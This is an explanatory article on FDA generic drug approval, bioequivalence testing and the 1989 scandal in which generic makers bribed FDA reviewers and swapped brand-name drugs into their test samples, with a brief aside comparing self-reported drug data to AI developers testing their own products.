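# FDA inspections and falsified drug data: the 1989 generic drug scandal and Ranbaxy

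## How generic drugs are approved and what the FDA takes on trust

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name medicine, with the same active ingredient, strength and dosage form. Another company sells it at a lower price, usually after the patents on the original expire. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve each generic before it goes on sale. When deciding whether to approve a drug, the agency relies on data that the manufacturer submits. It also sends inspectors to factories to see how companies make their drugs and keep their records.

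Relying on drug makers to report their own test data has failed badly at least twice. In 1989 a bribery case inside the FDA led to special inspections, which found false test data at many generic drug makers. From 2005, inspectors following up a whistleblower's account found false data at the Indian company Ranbaxy, which pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2013. The two cases are also relevant to a newer problem, because AI developers run and report many of the safety tests on their own products.

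### The abbreviated application and the race to file it

Before 1984, a company that wanted to copy a drug had to submit a full application, which often meant running its own clinical trials on a medicine the FDA already considered safe and effective. Few companies did so, and generics made up only 19% of US prescription purchases in 1984, according to the FDA's *40th Anniversary of the Generic Drug Approval Pathway*. The Hatch-Waxman Act of that year created the abbreviated new drug application (ANDA), which relies on the brand-name drug's safety and efficacy trials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pharmaceutical Patent Disputes* (2025), the generic maker need only show that its product is pharmaceutically equivalent and bioequivalent to the original, meaning that it contains the same drug in the same form and delivers it to the body in the same way. This spares the company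 research costs that can run from hundreds of millions to several billion dollars. Generics now fill more than 90% of US prescriptions.

The Act also gave generic makers a reason to be the first to challenge a brand-name drug's patents. Brand-name companies list these patents in an FDA publication known as the Orange Book. A generic maker that does not want to wait for a patent to expire can certify that the patent is invalid or that its copy does not infringe it. If the patent holder sues within 45 days, the FDA generally cannot approve the generic for 30 months while the case proceeds. In return for risking a lawsuit, the first company to file such a challenge gets 180 days of exclusive sales, during which the FDA cannot approve later applications for the same drug.

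Those 180 days are worth a great deal because generic prices collapse once several companies compete. An FDA price study found that a generic with no generic rival sold for 39% less than the brand had. The discount was 54% with two producers, 79% with four, and more than 95% with six or more. On these figures, the first filer can charge about 60% of the old price for half a year, and most of the profit in a generic may come in that window. In *FTC v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an estimate that the period could be "worth several hundred million dollars." It could be worth more for a very popular drug. Ranbaxy sold $600 million of its copy of the cholesterol drug Lipitor in the first six months. The exclusivity does not stop the brand-name company from selling an unbranded version of its own drug during the same period, and the FTC, the US competition authority, found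 that this had become increasingly common.

The reward depends on the day of filing. FDA's *180-Day Exclusivity* (2017) explains that companies filing on the same first day share the reward, and that an application qualifies if it appears complete enough for reviewers to begin work. Eban (2013), in *Dirty medicine*, a magazine investigation of Ranbaxy, described generic-drug executives camping out in the FDA's parking lot to file first. A rival may file while a company is still making and testing its drug properly, so the law rewards speed in assembling the evidence on which approval depends.

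### Bioequivalence, with numbers

That evidence is of three main kinds: a bioequivalence study, stability data and batch records.

A bioequivalence study tests in people whether the generic reaches the bloodstream at the same rate and to the same extent as the brand-name drug. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) sets out the usual design, in which each healthy volunteer takes both products in random order, with enough time between them for the first dose to clear the body. Staff take 12 to 18 blood samples per dose, and a laboratory measures the drug concentration in each. Plotted against time, the concentrations form a curve that rises and then falls. Two measurements summarize the curve: the peak concentration and the area under the curve, which reflects the total amount absorbed.

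For each measurement the applicant divides the generic's average by the brand's. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval around this ratio, which is a range that allows for chance variation in the results. The whole interval must lie between 80% and 125%. People sometimes take this to mean that a generic may be 20% weaker than the original, but the interval has a width, so the ratio itself has to sit well inside the limits. *Pharmacokinetics and Bioequivalence of Two Formulations of Febuxostat 40-Mg and 80-Mg Tablets*, a study of a gout drug in 24 volunteers, shows how tight this can be. At the higher dose the test tablet's peak averaged 91.78% of the comparison product's, which sounds close enough. The interval ran from 79.48% to 105.99%, however, and so would have missed the US lower limit by about half a point. (The tablet passed under the wider limits for peak concentration that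 applied to the study, 70% to 143%.)

An invented example shows what cheating can do. Suppose that 24 volunteers take a brand-name drug and a somewhat weak generic. The area under the curve averages 1,000 units for the brand and 880 for the generic, a ratio of 88%. Suppose also that the same person's absorption of the same drug varies by about 23% from one dose to the next. To get the ends of the interval, the statistician divides and multiplies the ratio by

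exp(t × s × √(2/n)) = exp(1.717 × 0.227 × √(2/24)) ≈ 1.12

Here n is the number of volunteers, s is the variation within a person on a logarithmic scale, and t is a standard statistical value for a 90% interval in a study of this size. The interval is 78.6% to 98.5%, so the generic fails.

An honest company can then improve the tablet or pay for a larger study. With 48 volunteers and the same ratio, the interval would narrow to about 81% to 95%, and the drug would pass. Neither option would be quick, and a tablet that delivered only 75% would still fail in a larger study.

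A dishonest company can put brand-name tablets in the generic's place. The study then compares the brand with itself, so the ratio is close to 100%.

| What the volunteers take as "the generic" | Ratio to brand | 90% interval | Today's rule | 1980s 20% convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very weak generic | 75% | 67.0% to 83.9% | Fails | Fails |
| A somewhat weak generic | 88% | 78.6% to 98.5% | Fails | Passes |
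| The brand-name drug itself | 100% | 89.4% to 111.9% | Passes | Passes |

The last column shows the looser standard of the 1980s. From the early 1970s, the FDA's convention was that the generic's average area under the curve had to come within 20% of the brand's, according to BEBAC's *A Short History of Bioequivalence*. A companion test, the 80/20 rule, required that the study find no statistically significant difference between the products and have at least an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference. The 88% tablet passes both tests. The confidence-interval rule arrived with FDA guidance in 1992, according to Schall and Endrenyi (2010), in *Bioequivalence*, too late for the drugs in the 1989 scandal. It would not have stopped a swap in any case. When a company switches the tablets, as some did in the late 1980s, the blood levels still come from real volunteers and the statistics are correct,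 so a reviewer cannot tell from the figures that the sample is falsely labeled.

Bioequivalence has held up well as a scientific method. Schall and Endrenyi describe a literature search from 2000 that found essentially no cases in which a product approved as bioequivalent had failed to work like the original. Their reassurance covers only drugs approved "under a proper regulatory regime", which presumably includes making sure that the volunteers in a study take the right tablets.

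The applicant pays for the study, and since the 1989 scandal an independent company has had to carry it out. The FDA receives each volunteer's blood concentrations at each time point, the order in which the volunteer took the two products, the lot numbers and the statistical analysis. Applicants must also report failed studies of the same formulation and explain the failures. They may drop an outlier only if a note made during the study records a breach of the protocol, such as a clinician's entry that a volunteer did not swallow the tablet. Most of these rules depend on records that the applicant or its contractor wrote. However, samples of both products must remain in storage for five years, so an investigator who becomes suspicious can analyze the tablets themselves.

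### Stability data and batch records

Stability testing establishes a drug's shelf life, and the manufacturer's own laboratory usually does it. Staff store samples at a set temperature and humidity, remove some at set intervals, such as three, six and twelve months, and measure how much of the active ingredient is left and what it has broken down into. The chemistry is routine, but the wait is a problem for a company racing to file. Storage at higher temperatures can give an early indication, but a genuine twelve-month result takes twelve months. The results are also easy to make up. A drug that keeps well might contain 99.8% of the labeled amount at three months, 99.5% at six and 99.1% at twelve, and anyone who knows the product could write down similar figures without testing a sample. The FDA mostly sees the finished table, while the company keeps the raw data, meaning the original readings,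 logbooks and instrument files.

A batch record is the factory's signed and dated account of how workers made one batch, with what ingredients and in what quantities. An application includes the record for the exhibit batch, which supplied the tablets that the volunteers swallowed and the laboratory aged. The rest of the evidence depends on this record, because the company undertakes to make the tablets it sells in the same way. If the batch was much smaller than recorded, or contained different ingredients, then even honest test results describe a different product from the one in the pharmacy.

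After approval, manufacturers must keep the same kind of paperwork for every batch they sell, under legally binding standards known as good manufacturing practice (GMP). A history of the FDA's work in this field, quoted by BEBAC, describes a case that shows why such standards are needed. In 1971 the agency investigated a generic version of digoxin, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. It found that one manufacturer mixed the ingredients by putting them in a 55-gallon drum, closing the lid and rolling the drum across the floor a few times. The tablets contained anywhere from 10% to 156% of the proper amount. A laboratory that tested a handful of them might have drawn good ones, which is why regulators want to control the process as well as the finished pill.

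Documentation matters because if a company misstates its records, nobody can verify what is in the drug. US law can then treat the product as adulterated even if no one has shown that any pill is bad. Eban visited a contract laboratory in New Jersey where analysts wrote results in black ink and a second person checked them in red. The laboratory banned correction fluid, and nobody could discard data or set aside a test result without an investigation.

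### What inspectors do, and what the FDA can do next

FDA inspectors see the original records when they visit the plant. They walk the production lines, watch people work, read records and compare written procedures with actual practice. Some visits are routine. In a pre-approval inspection, they also check whether the application matches the plant's own files, and in a for-cause inspection they pursue a specific suspicion. Many plants go a long time without a visit. Eban cites a Government Accountability Office finding that in 2009 regulators inspected 40% of domestic drug plants and only 11% of foreign ones.

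If inspectors find problems, the FDA usually escalates its response in steps. At the end of the visit, the inspectors give the company a Form 483, which lists what they observed. The form is not a penalty, and the company normally replies with explanations and promises. For significant violations, the FDA may send a warning letter formally asking for correction. If the plant is abroad, the agency can also issue an import alert, which lets officers detain the listed products at the border without examining them. The strongest of these steps is a consent decree, a court order that the government and the company agree to and a judge can enforce. It may stop sales from particular plants until the company has proved their quality, and it may require outside auditors. A separate measure, the Application Integrity Policy of 1991, lets the FDA suspend its normal review of a company's applications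 until the company shows that its data are reliable.

The agency does not have to show that a drug has hurt anyone before it takes these steps. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Drugs Manufactured at the Dewas and Paonta Sahib* stated that the agency had no evidence of harm to patients when it issued warning letters and an import alert against two Ranbaxy plants, and that it was acting preventively because the manufacturing process fell short. It generally still admitted one antiviral drug from those plants because no other company supplied it to the United States. The FDA has to weigh the risk of a doubtful drug against the risk of having none, and that can make it act more slowly even when the findings are serious.

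The FDA uses all of these powers only after somebody notices that something is wrong. Until then, it largely takes the applicant's word. Eban quotes Gary Buehler, who headed the agency's generic drugs office for ten years, as saying in December 2009, "We depend on that information to be truthful." Buehler added that without ethical applicants "the whole house of cards will fall down." An inspector who wants to check has a limited number of days in the plant to tell invented data from real data, using a great many documents, nearly all written by the company, about tests that may have ended years earlier.

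## 1987 to 1989: bribed reviewers and switched drug samples

The 1989 scandal started with a complaint from a generic drug maker, not with an inspection. The company suspected that the FDA was approving its competitors' drugs out of turn. Its complaint led to criminal cases against FDA employees who had taken gifts from the companies whose applications they handled. While looking into the bribery, investigators discovered a separate fraud in which some companies had tested brand-name drugs and reported the results as those of their own generics.

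### A competitor's complaint

In 1987, Mylan Laboratories, a Pittsburgh drug maker, was struggling to get its generics approved and hired a private investigator. The Associated Press' *Generic Drug Industry Still Facing Fallout Of Probe* (1992) reports that the investigator searched the garbage of Charles Chang, an FDA chemist, and found evidence that Chang had accepted furniture and a free trip from a competitor, American Therapeutics. Chang headed one of the branches that reviewed the chemistry in generic applications. The trash can outside his home also held torn pages from American Therapeutics' application to copy the antidepressant trazodone, according to *Generic Drug Probe Includes Two More FDAers Being Investigated by US Attorney* in the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter. Gary Jordan, who prosecuted the case, told the Associated Press that if Chang had disposed of the evidence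 more carefully, it would have been "a difficult case to prosecute, if at all."

The FDA had apparently had warnings. James Ritz, who investigated misconduct by the agency's employees for fourteen years, said in a 2001 oral history for the FDA that his office looked into allegations about the generic drugs division around 1980. It found that Chang and others were too close to people in the industry, but the agency "just kind of glossed over it." Ritz also said that in the late 1980s somebody acting for Mylan's owner brought the FDA information about payoffs to a reviewer. Ritz and his colleagues wanted to interview this person, but their director insisted on doing it himself, and they never heard what came of it. Mylan's side eventually gave up on the agency and went to Congress.

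Ritz was speaking from memory and had learned some of this secondhand. In a similar account for Lachman Consultants, a former FDA official who dealt with the congressional investigators recalled that several companies complained of unfair treatment and that the agency would not investigate without proof.

The official record is firmer from June 1988, when a House oversight subcommittee received allegations that FDA employees were manipulating reviews to favor certain companies. The subcommittee referred the criminal allegations to the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, according to that office's *Follow-Up Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Generic Drug Approval Process*. The office's staff then investigated under the U.S. Attorney in Maryland.

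The first charges came in April 1989, about two years after Mylan hired its investigator. Prosecutors accused an FDA chemist of taking cash from drug companies, and a drug executive of making an illegal payment (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989). Chang resigned that month. On May 25 he pleaded guilty to two counts of interstate travel in aid of racketeering. The counts covered gifts shipped to him across state lines and a flight to New York, the first leg of a free trip to Hong Kong (Pink Sheet, *Former FDAer pleads guilty*). A judge later fined him $10,000 and sentenced him to a year of work release (Pink Sheet, *Former FDA Chemist Chang Gets One-Year Work Release*).

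### What the gifts bought

Some of the payments were small. Walter Kletch, an FDA review chemist, took two $500 gift certificates from the president of a company whose applications he reviewed, according to the FDA's *Walter S. Kletch; Denial of Hearing; Final Debarment Order* (1994). Ashok Patel, a senior vice president of Par Pharmaceuticals, gave about $4,500 to the branch chief who supervised the chemists reviewing Par's applications. Both men pleaded guilty in 1989. Kletch later argued that the gift reflected a social relationship, and Patel argued that the branch chief had repeatedly asked for money.

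It is unclear what Patel got in return. The judge who sentenced him saw no evidence that the branch chief had done Par a favor, and compared the payments to insurance. According to the FDA's *Ashok Patel; Denial of Hearing and Final Debarment Order* (1994), the judge said the payments were meant to ensure there was somebody friendly in the office so that "when you do get the application[s] they don't hide them."

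Chang did more in return for the gifts he received. The FDA's rule was to review applications in the order they arrived, but Ritz said that Chang and others sent some companies' applications to fast reviewers and the rest to slow ones. According to the Pink Sheet, Chang also told the court that he had given American Therapeutics information from other companies' files before American Therapeutics had submitted a competing application. Marvin Seife, an official in the generic drugs division, testified that at one point it had seemed only that Chang might be speeding up the company's reviews. A congressman asked whether Seife had tried to identify the competitors that this might have delayed, and Seife had not.

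A better place in the queue could be worth far more than the gifts, because the first company approved had an advantage even without the 180 days of exclusive sales. When Mylan sued several competitors and FDA employees, it argued that the first generic on sale fills all the initial orders and usually keeps a large share of the market after others arrive. Mylan asked for at least $200 million in damages.

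In *Mylan Laboratories, Inc. v. AKZO, NV*, federal judge Ramsey (1991) dismissed the antitrust claims, reasoning that the alleged bribes had changed which companies were competing but had not reduced competition. He let a racketeering claim proceed against most of the defendants. Mylan had an interest in the outcome, and some of its allegations were weaker than others. One defendant, Quantum, produced FDA records to show that Mylan had won approval first whenever the two companies competed. But Mylan had taken most of its facts from the congressional investigation, and everyone prosecutors had charged by August 1991 had pleaded guilty.

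### How the FDA's procedures allowed it

The Inspector General's auditors examined the generic drugs division while the criminal cases were going on. In August 1989 they reported that managers assigned and reassigned applications arbitrarily, that reviewers had few written standards, and that the division had no adequate system for checking the quality of finished reviews.

Investigators also found that managers sometimes gave one chemist several companies' applications for the same drug. A corrupt chemist could then tell one company about the faults in its application before telling the others, or skim one application and check its competitors' line by line. The victims would have had trouble noticing, because the FDA sent nearly every applicant a letter listing deficiencies, and a long list was no particular reason to suspect foul play.

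The number of applications to the division had also tripled since the 1984 law, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Perspectives of Drug Manufacturers* (1990), and managers could not easily see where each one was. In July 1990 the Inspector General published a second critical report, on the division's tracking database. The Pink Sheet reported that the report's recommendations included correcting the records of which reviewer had which application and using the database to compare approval times. Such comparisons might have shown that some companies' applications were moving unusually fast.

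The FDA was slow to fix these problems. When the auditors returned in 1991, the agency's stated policy was to send applications for the same drug to different reviewers if they arrived together. But the auditors found that when five companies applied on the same day to copy ketoprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug, a branch chief gave all five applications to one reviewer. Reviewers' backlogs ranged from 5 applications to 53, so two companies that applied on the same day could face very different waits. The FDA pointed to 30 new procedural guides, including one on shredding carbons and drafts, but the auditors could not find one that explained how to review the substance of an application.

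All of these recommendations were about treating companies fairly and consistently. They would have made bribery harder, but a company that submitted false data could still have been approved when its turn came.

### Brand-name drugs in generic capsules

Dyazide, made by SmithKline, was a leading blood pressure drug, and two companies sold generic versions. One of them, Vitarine Pharmaceuticals, withdrew its version in mid-1989 after admitting that it had substituted the brand-name drug for its own during the approval process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported* (1989). For bioequivalence testing, Vitarine sent capsules with its own shells and SmithKline's drug inside, according to Citeline's *Par's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch*.

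Vitarine's executives blamed former employees, including Steven Colton, the vice president for research and development. Colton later received a 27-month sentence for making false statements to the FDA. According to the Pink Sheet's *Debarment proceedings*, his case involved six brand-name drugs that a testing laboratory had received disguised as Vitarine generics. The switching was therefore a repeated practice, and Dyazide was only the first example to become public.

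The other company was Bolar Pharmaceutical, one of the largest generic drug makers in the country. It had also submitted SmithKline's Dyazide for testing in place of its own product, according to the Pink Sheet's *Bolar, Vitarine and Execs Raisfeld and Jordan Indicted*. After Vitarine recalled its capsules, Bolar's was the only generic Dyazide left, and neither company had shown that its copy worked like the original. The former FDA official writing for Lachman Consultants wrote that Dyazide was difficult to make, which may be why both companies cheated.

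Bolar sometimes substituted the brand-name drug in comparison tests for its other generics too, and sent the results to the FDA to win approval, according to the Department of Justice's *Circa Pharmaceuticals Pays U.S. $2.7 Million to Resolve Liability* (1996), which uses the company's later name. It also kept a second set of manufacturing records to show inspectors. In 1991 Bolar pleaded guilty to 21 violations, paid $10 million in fines and agreed to withdraw almost all its approved generics. Its president and several other employees also pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Two years later Bolar paid another $1 million after pleading no contest to a charge of trying to fix the price of generic Dyazide.

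For some time, it was unclear how common switching was. By September 1989, five companies had been publicly linked to possible switches, but the FDA had confirmed only two, according to the Pink Sheet's *Superpharm Bio Sample Switch Alleged*.

An honest, careful reviewer would probably have approved these drugs too. The FDA divided each application among specialists in bioequivalence, labeling and chemistry, and the chemist combined their conclusions and recommended whether to approve it. They all relied on documents the company had submitted, and nothing in the figures revealed the switch. Finding it required comparing the capsules used in the study with those the company actually made.

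Even laboratory tests did not help if the company chose the sample. Ritz recalled that when the FDA wanted a sample of one Bolar product, Bolar supplied the brand-name drug instead, and the agency's own test found it equivalent.

In August and September 1989, when the scandal was already in the newspapers, the HHS Office of Inspector General interviewed 16 generic drug makers about the FDA's review process. Fifteen said the agency was effective in ensuring that the drugs it approved were safe and effective, and ten called its reviews thorough. One said reviewers were known for looking for uncrossed t's and undotted i's. A more useful comment came from another maker, who complained that reviewers "don't go to laboratories or plants," where the switched samples were.

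### Who noticed and whom they told

The people who switched the samples were the first to know about the fraud, but they had the most to lose by admitting it. Competitors had a reason to speak up but knew much less. Mylan could see that other companies were winning approvals ahead of it and could pay someone to investigate why, but it had no comparable way to find out what the volunteers in another company's study had swallowed.

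Complaining to the FDA also seemed risky. Few of the companies that the Inspector General's staff interviewed had ever made a formal complaint, even about an ordinary disagreement over an application, mainly because they feared retaliation. They believed the agency "has a long memory." One company that did complain got its drug approved but thought its complaint had caused resentment that created problems for it later.

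Some FDA employees did report corruption. Ritz described a reviewer who found $20,000 in an envelope that a visitor from a drug company had left on his desk. He reported it right away, and years later he would still shake when the subject came up. But he couldn't have reported the switched samples, because he never saw them.

The contract laboratories that ran the bioequivalence studies were better able to detect switched samples because they handled the tablets. In 1982 Bolar hired one of them, PharmaKinetics Laboratories of Baltimore, to compare its copy of the psychiatric drug Mellaril with the original. After looking at four batches of Bolar's tablets, PharmaKinetics refused to run the study and wrote to Bolar that it believed the tablets were Mellaril. Bolar then sent tablets that looked legitimate, the study went ahead, and the FDA approved the drug. An FDA spokesman told the Los Angeles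 Times in 1989 that the version on sale was "the real thing."

There is no sign that PharmaKinetics told the FDA. When the story came out in 1989, the laboratory said in a statement about its refusal that it had raised its suspicions with the manufacturer, and the FDA spokesman said that the agency had discovered the letter during its investigation of the bribery and fraud. The FDA therefore seems to have learned of the incident seven years late. If the agency had known in 1982, it might have looked harder at Bolar before the 1984 law brought in a surge of new applications. PharmaKinetics avoided running a bogus study by turning the tablets away, but going further and reporting a paying customer to the government might have lost it business.

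The laboratory was not a reliable safeguard in any case. It was among those that received Vitarine's disguised drugs, and it was later convicted in the scandal. Capsules are also harder to judge by eye than tablets because the shell can hide what is inside, though a switch can still be noticed from the color of the contents. In June 1989, PharmaKinetics staff wrote memos questioning the color of a test sample of Bolar's generic Dyazide, which was "darker yellow" than other Bolar samples, according to the Pink Sheet's *SmithKline Attacks Generic Substitution for Dyazide*. The House subcommittee told the FDA about the memos on August 1.

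## 1989 to 1990: how special inspections exposed false records

In April and May 1989, as the first bribery charges became public, the FDA began for-cause inspections of 12 generic drug makers. It picked companies where it expected to find violations. The Pink Sheet reported that inspectors took copies of at least three of each company's applications into the plant and compared them with the records there.

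### What the two rounds found

In September Paul Vogel, deputy director of the FDA's generic drug compliance staff, told the House oversight subcommittee that inspectors had found problems at ten of the 12 companies. These ranged from missing paperwork to formulas that differed from those the FDA had approved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Only 2 of 12 Generic Drug Makers Found Free of Problems*. The two companies without problems, Able and Zenith, made and sold very little. Able produced only one generic drug, and Zenith was just emerging from bankruptcy. The FDA's close monitoring of Zenith in 1987 and 1988 had helped push it into bankruptcy but apparently got it to follow the rules.

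Most of the ten had not clearly committed fraud. In November the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, told the subcommittee that four of the suspect companies had misrepresented information in their applications, the Pink Sheet reported. Eight had other problems, such as poor manufacturing practice or unapproved changes in how they made a drug. (Young counted 11 suspect companies, perhaps because he treated Par and its subsidiary Quad as one.) By then this first round had led to 54 product recalls.

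The second round began in September at 20 companies that the FDA did not suspect but chose because they held many approvals. They included Mylan and Barr Laboratories, another company that had complained of favoritism. The FDA had started to inspect Barr in May, at about the time the company testified to Congress, but stopped after the subcommittee's chairman, John Dingell, wrote that the timing suggested retaliation.

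Inspectors found little wrong at several large companies. Barr received a six-line list of minor violations, and inspectors who spent four weeks at Lederle's plant in Pearl River, New York, issued no Form 483 at all, according to the Pink Sheet. Biocraft Laboratories received six observations covering three plants and said in a press release that the FDA had found it "free of fraud." Labeling errors can happen even when records are honest, and the next month Biocraft recalled tablets labeled as chloroquine, a malaria drug, that were really furosemide, a diuretic.

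By mid-November the FDA had finished its checks at eight of the 20. It reported no serious problems at Martech, Mutual, Mylan and Roxane, clear evidence of fraud at Quantum Pharmics, and signs of possible fraud at three others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report on Generic Drug Firms Finds Fraud but No 'Poison Pills'*. In 1990 the agency announced that it had also found discrepancies in applications from Chelsea Laboratories and Interpharm. James Ritz, who later joined the task force that investigated these companies, said in his oral history for the FDA that every one of the thirty or so companies had problems, though he could not say that all had committed fraud. Minor violations would explain some of the difference from the FDA's findings, but Ritz was speaking twelve years later, and his account doesn't fit Lederle's result.

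A clean result did not prove much either. In July 1989 a senior executive at Mutual told an FDA investigator that the company had never reprocessed a batch of drugs. In 1992 a former production manager told prosecutors that Mutual did so routinely. Workers ground up tablets that had split or come out too soft, sometimes added more lubricant, pressed them again, and switched batch numbers to hide the reprocessing. Mutual pleaded guilty in 1994. Inspectors also checked only part of each company's files. Across both rounds, they audited about 380 applications, or nearly 12% of those the companies held.

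### Quantities, dates and colors

Inspectors often exposed a false record by comparing it with another record that nobody had changed. For example, Par's records for its muscle relaxant Orphengesic listed a batch of 50,000 tablets as the source of the samples it sent for testing. An FDA investigator checked how much raw material Par had used and calculated that it was enough for only 25,000 tablets, according to Citeline. Par told the agency that somebody might have falsified the batch record to hide that the company had cut the production run in half. Par then recalled the drug.

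This check works because a drug factory records the same event in several places. Warehouse staff record when an ingredient arrives and how much leaves, and production staff separately record how much goes into the batch. Anyone who inflates the batch record also has to alter the warehouse's figures, and may need other people's help to do it. When an inventory card did not match the batch record for one of Par's antidepressants, R. K. Patel, a founder of the company, told employees to falsify the card during the inspection, but they refused.

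At Vitarine, the FDA's Laurence Daurio found overstated batch sizes and missing batch and inventory records. The company recalled 12 drugs in mid-May and soon stopped distributing 25 products. Daurio later used a research notebook to confirm that batch records were false. The notebook was kept by a subordinate of Steven Colton, the vice president whom Vitarine blamed for its substitutions of brand-name drugs.

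Halsey Drug had applied to sell a combination of two antibacterial drugs, sulfamethoxazole and trimethoprim. The Pink Sheet reported that, according to Halsey's own records, the raw materials reached the company some time after it had supposedly used them to make the exhibit batch. Halsey withdrew the applications. Inspectors at another company, Alra, found that workers had recorded some production steps before carrying them out. This could have been dishonest or just careless, but the subcommittee pointed out that a company could easily use such habits to cover up fraud. At Superpharm, investigators found several different batch records for the same lot number.

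By November 1989, the FDA had also collected more than 1,500 drug samples left over from bioequivalence studies at three large contract laboratories in the United States and Canada. They included tablets of clonidine, a blood pressure drug, that Interpharm had sent to PharmaKinetics before winning approval in October 1986. Those tablets were peach-colored, but the tablets of the same strength that Interpharm was selling were blue, according to Citeline's *Interpharm Recalling Three Strengths of Generic Clonidine*.

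FDA staff searched Interpharm's manufacturing records and found no sign that it had ever made a peach batch. But the containers of peach tablets carried the same batch number as blue tablets described in the application. The brand-name drug was peach at that strength, which would suggest another substitution like those for Dyazide, though Citeline noted that the tablets may instead have come from another generic maker. Either way, the study gave the FDA no information about the drug patients were taking. Interpharm recalled it in June 1990, more than three and a half years after its approval. The FDA had approved the application in a record 159 days, while Mylan had waited 925 days for its own clonidine to be approved.

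Odd-looking samples are not always so easy to interpret. In a sample from an American Therapeutics bioequivalence study, inspectors found capsules bearing another company's logo, although the batch record listed American Therapeutics' own capsules. The company's lawyer said it had run short of empty capsules for a research batch and had filled some made for Squibb, for which it did contract work. The explanation is plausible, but in giving it the company admitted that its batch record was wrong. American Therapeutics had withdrawn the application and never sold the drug.

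### Rewritten records and private notebooks

Chelsea's method was harder to catch. In the mid-to-late 1980s, its staff often rewrote the manufacturing records of exhibit batches before submitting an application, so that the records described procedures the company had not used. A rewritten record may not look odd, because the person rewriting it can make every entry match the application. To expose the falsification, an investigator needs the original record, a witness, or other evidence of what happened.

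One Chelsea case involved meclofenamate, an arthritis drug. The company combined two test batches, generated laboratory data from the mixture, and sent the FDA a false record of a pilot batch, according to the Pink Sheet. It also made some test batches in its research facility but told the FDA it had made them on the production line. Chelsea pleaded guilty in April 1992 and paid $500,000.

Chelsea argued that the variations in its records were minor. The Pink Sheet reported that the company had consulted experts who thought them immaterial to the safety, effectiveness or quality of its drugs. This may have been true of some products. But the FDA had approved the drugs based partly on those records, and the agency could not tell which differences were minor without an accurate account of how Chelsea had made the test batches.

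Par, by contrast, kept some accurate records but hid them. Gary Tunkavige, the FDA's lead investigator there, found that research staff wrote some laboratory results on scrap paper or in unofficial notebooks and only later added them to the official record. Staff could therefore leave out a failed test, and Tunkavige told Congress that the practice "provides an opportunity to selectively report data."

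Tunkavige also showed the subcommittee a school composition book marked "off-the-record." Its entries described reworking products without authorization, re-creating a batch record, and adding an unapproved ingredient to two lots of megestrol, a hormone drug. Employees working on a hydrocortisone cream had tried to "evaporate water to increase the potency." Another entry read, "Everything kept off the record, Jay knows about this." The FDA believed Jay was Jay Patel, Par's former director of quality assurance, who declined to answer the subcommittee's questions.

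People who falsified official records had practical reasons to write down the truth somewhere else. Workers who make a drug by an unapproved method have to remember how they made it, and the official batch record doesn't show the method they used. An informal notebook is therefore more useful to inspectors than many boxes of signed forms.

### From a false record to a recall

A drug did not come off the market as soon as the FDA found false records. To withdraw an approval, the agency had to publish its reasons and give the company a chance to ask for a hearing. In the meantime, it could change the drug's official rating to tell pharmacists that they should no longer substitute it for the brand, and it could press the company to recall the drug voluntarily.

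How quickly sales stopped therefore depended a good deal on the company. Quantum's owner, American Home Products, closed the plant temporarily in September 1989, when the allegations first surfaced. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Seeks Removal of 2 Dozen Generic Drugs* reports that the owner later blamed false information filed by the managers who ran Quantum before the acquisition. On November 15, the FDA wrote to Quantum that it would seek to withdraw 25 approvals. The company said it had already recalled most of those drugs by then.

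Chelsea held out longer. In February 1990 the FDA proposed withdrawing nine of Chelsea's approvals, and the company stopped making the suspect products at about that time, but in December 1990 it was still refusing to recall what it had already shipped. It began recalling 53 products in November 1991. By then it believed that little was left on the market, and patients had presumably taken the rest.

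### Switched samples and second sets of records

Some companies responded to the inspections by creating new false evidence. At Par, Tunkavige asked for tablets left over from the bioequivalence study of its generic Maxzide, another blood pressure drug. On July 6, 1989, R. K. Patel substituted tablets from a current production batch. Another Par official saw the switch, and the matter reached the board. Par told the FDA on July 21 and recalled the drug three days later.

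Dingell suspected that the original sample was actually the brand-name drug. The FDA suggested instead that the sample lacked an ingredient, sodium bicarbonate, and prosecutors later supported that explanation. They charged in 1992 that Par's test batch had passed its bioequivalence study without sodium bicarbonate, and that Par added it afterward because the first formula had failed stability testing. According to the Pink Sheet's account of the indictment, employees then falsified laboratory records to make it appear that the ingredient had been there all along.

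On this account, Par made the drug that the volunteers took, but its recipe differed from that of the drug on sale. A chemist with a genuine sample could have discovered this, so Par had good reason to keep the sample from the FDA. A court later convicted Satish Shah, a research supervisor, of making a false statement about the drug's formulation and testing. The statement consisted of pilot batch records submitted to the agency, according to the FDA's *Satish R. Shah; Denial of Hearing and Final Debarment Order* (1994).

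Bolar's deception was more elaborate. The company kept a second set of records, called "coversheets," that described the approved formula even when it had used a different one, the Department of Justice said. During an inspection from August to October 1989, its staff gave investigators a report on a raw material lot that had never existed, along with made-up production records for four other drugs, according to the Pink Sheet's *Bolar former reg affairs director charged*.

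Laboratory notebooks were a particular danger to Bolar because chemists had recorded in them what they really did. In September 1989 Gena Finelli, the director of research and development, told chemists to lie to the FDA about whether the notebooks existed. Prosecutors said Finelli was following a Bolar officer's instruction, according to the Pink Sheet's *Bolar's Former R&D Director Finelli Charged With Obstructing FDA Inspection*. A senior officer also persuaded Juan Rodriguez, a product development manager, to rewrite a personal log to remove any mention of a January 1987 lot of generic Dyazide. Somebody destroyed the original log, but Rodriguez had first made a copy, which he gave to the government.

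PharmaKinetics, the contract laboratory in Baltimore, also helped Bolar get rid of physical evidence. In June 1989, after the news about Vitarine, PharmaKinetics's chief scientific officer, Mark Perkal, examined the samples of generic Dyazide that Bolar had supplied for testing and found that they were SmithKline's drug. Instead of telling the FDA, he let a Bolar executive replace them with Bolar's own product and wrote a false memo about the meeting. FDA investigators arrived a few days later, and no one told them about the switch, according to the Pink Sheet's *Former PharmaKinetics Exec Perkal Sentenced to Four Months Home Detention*.

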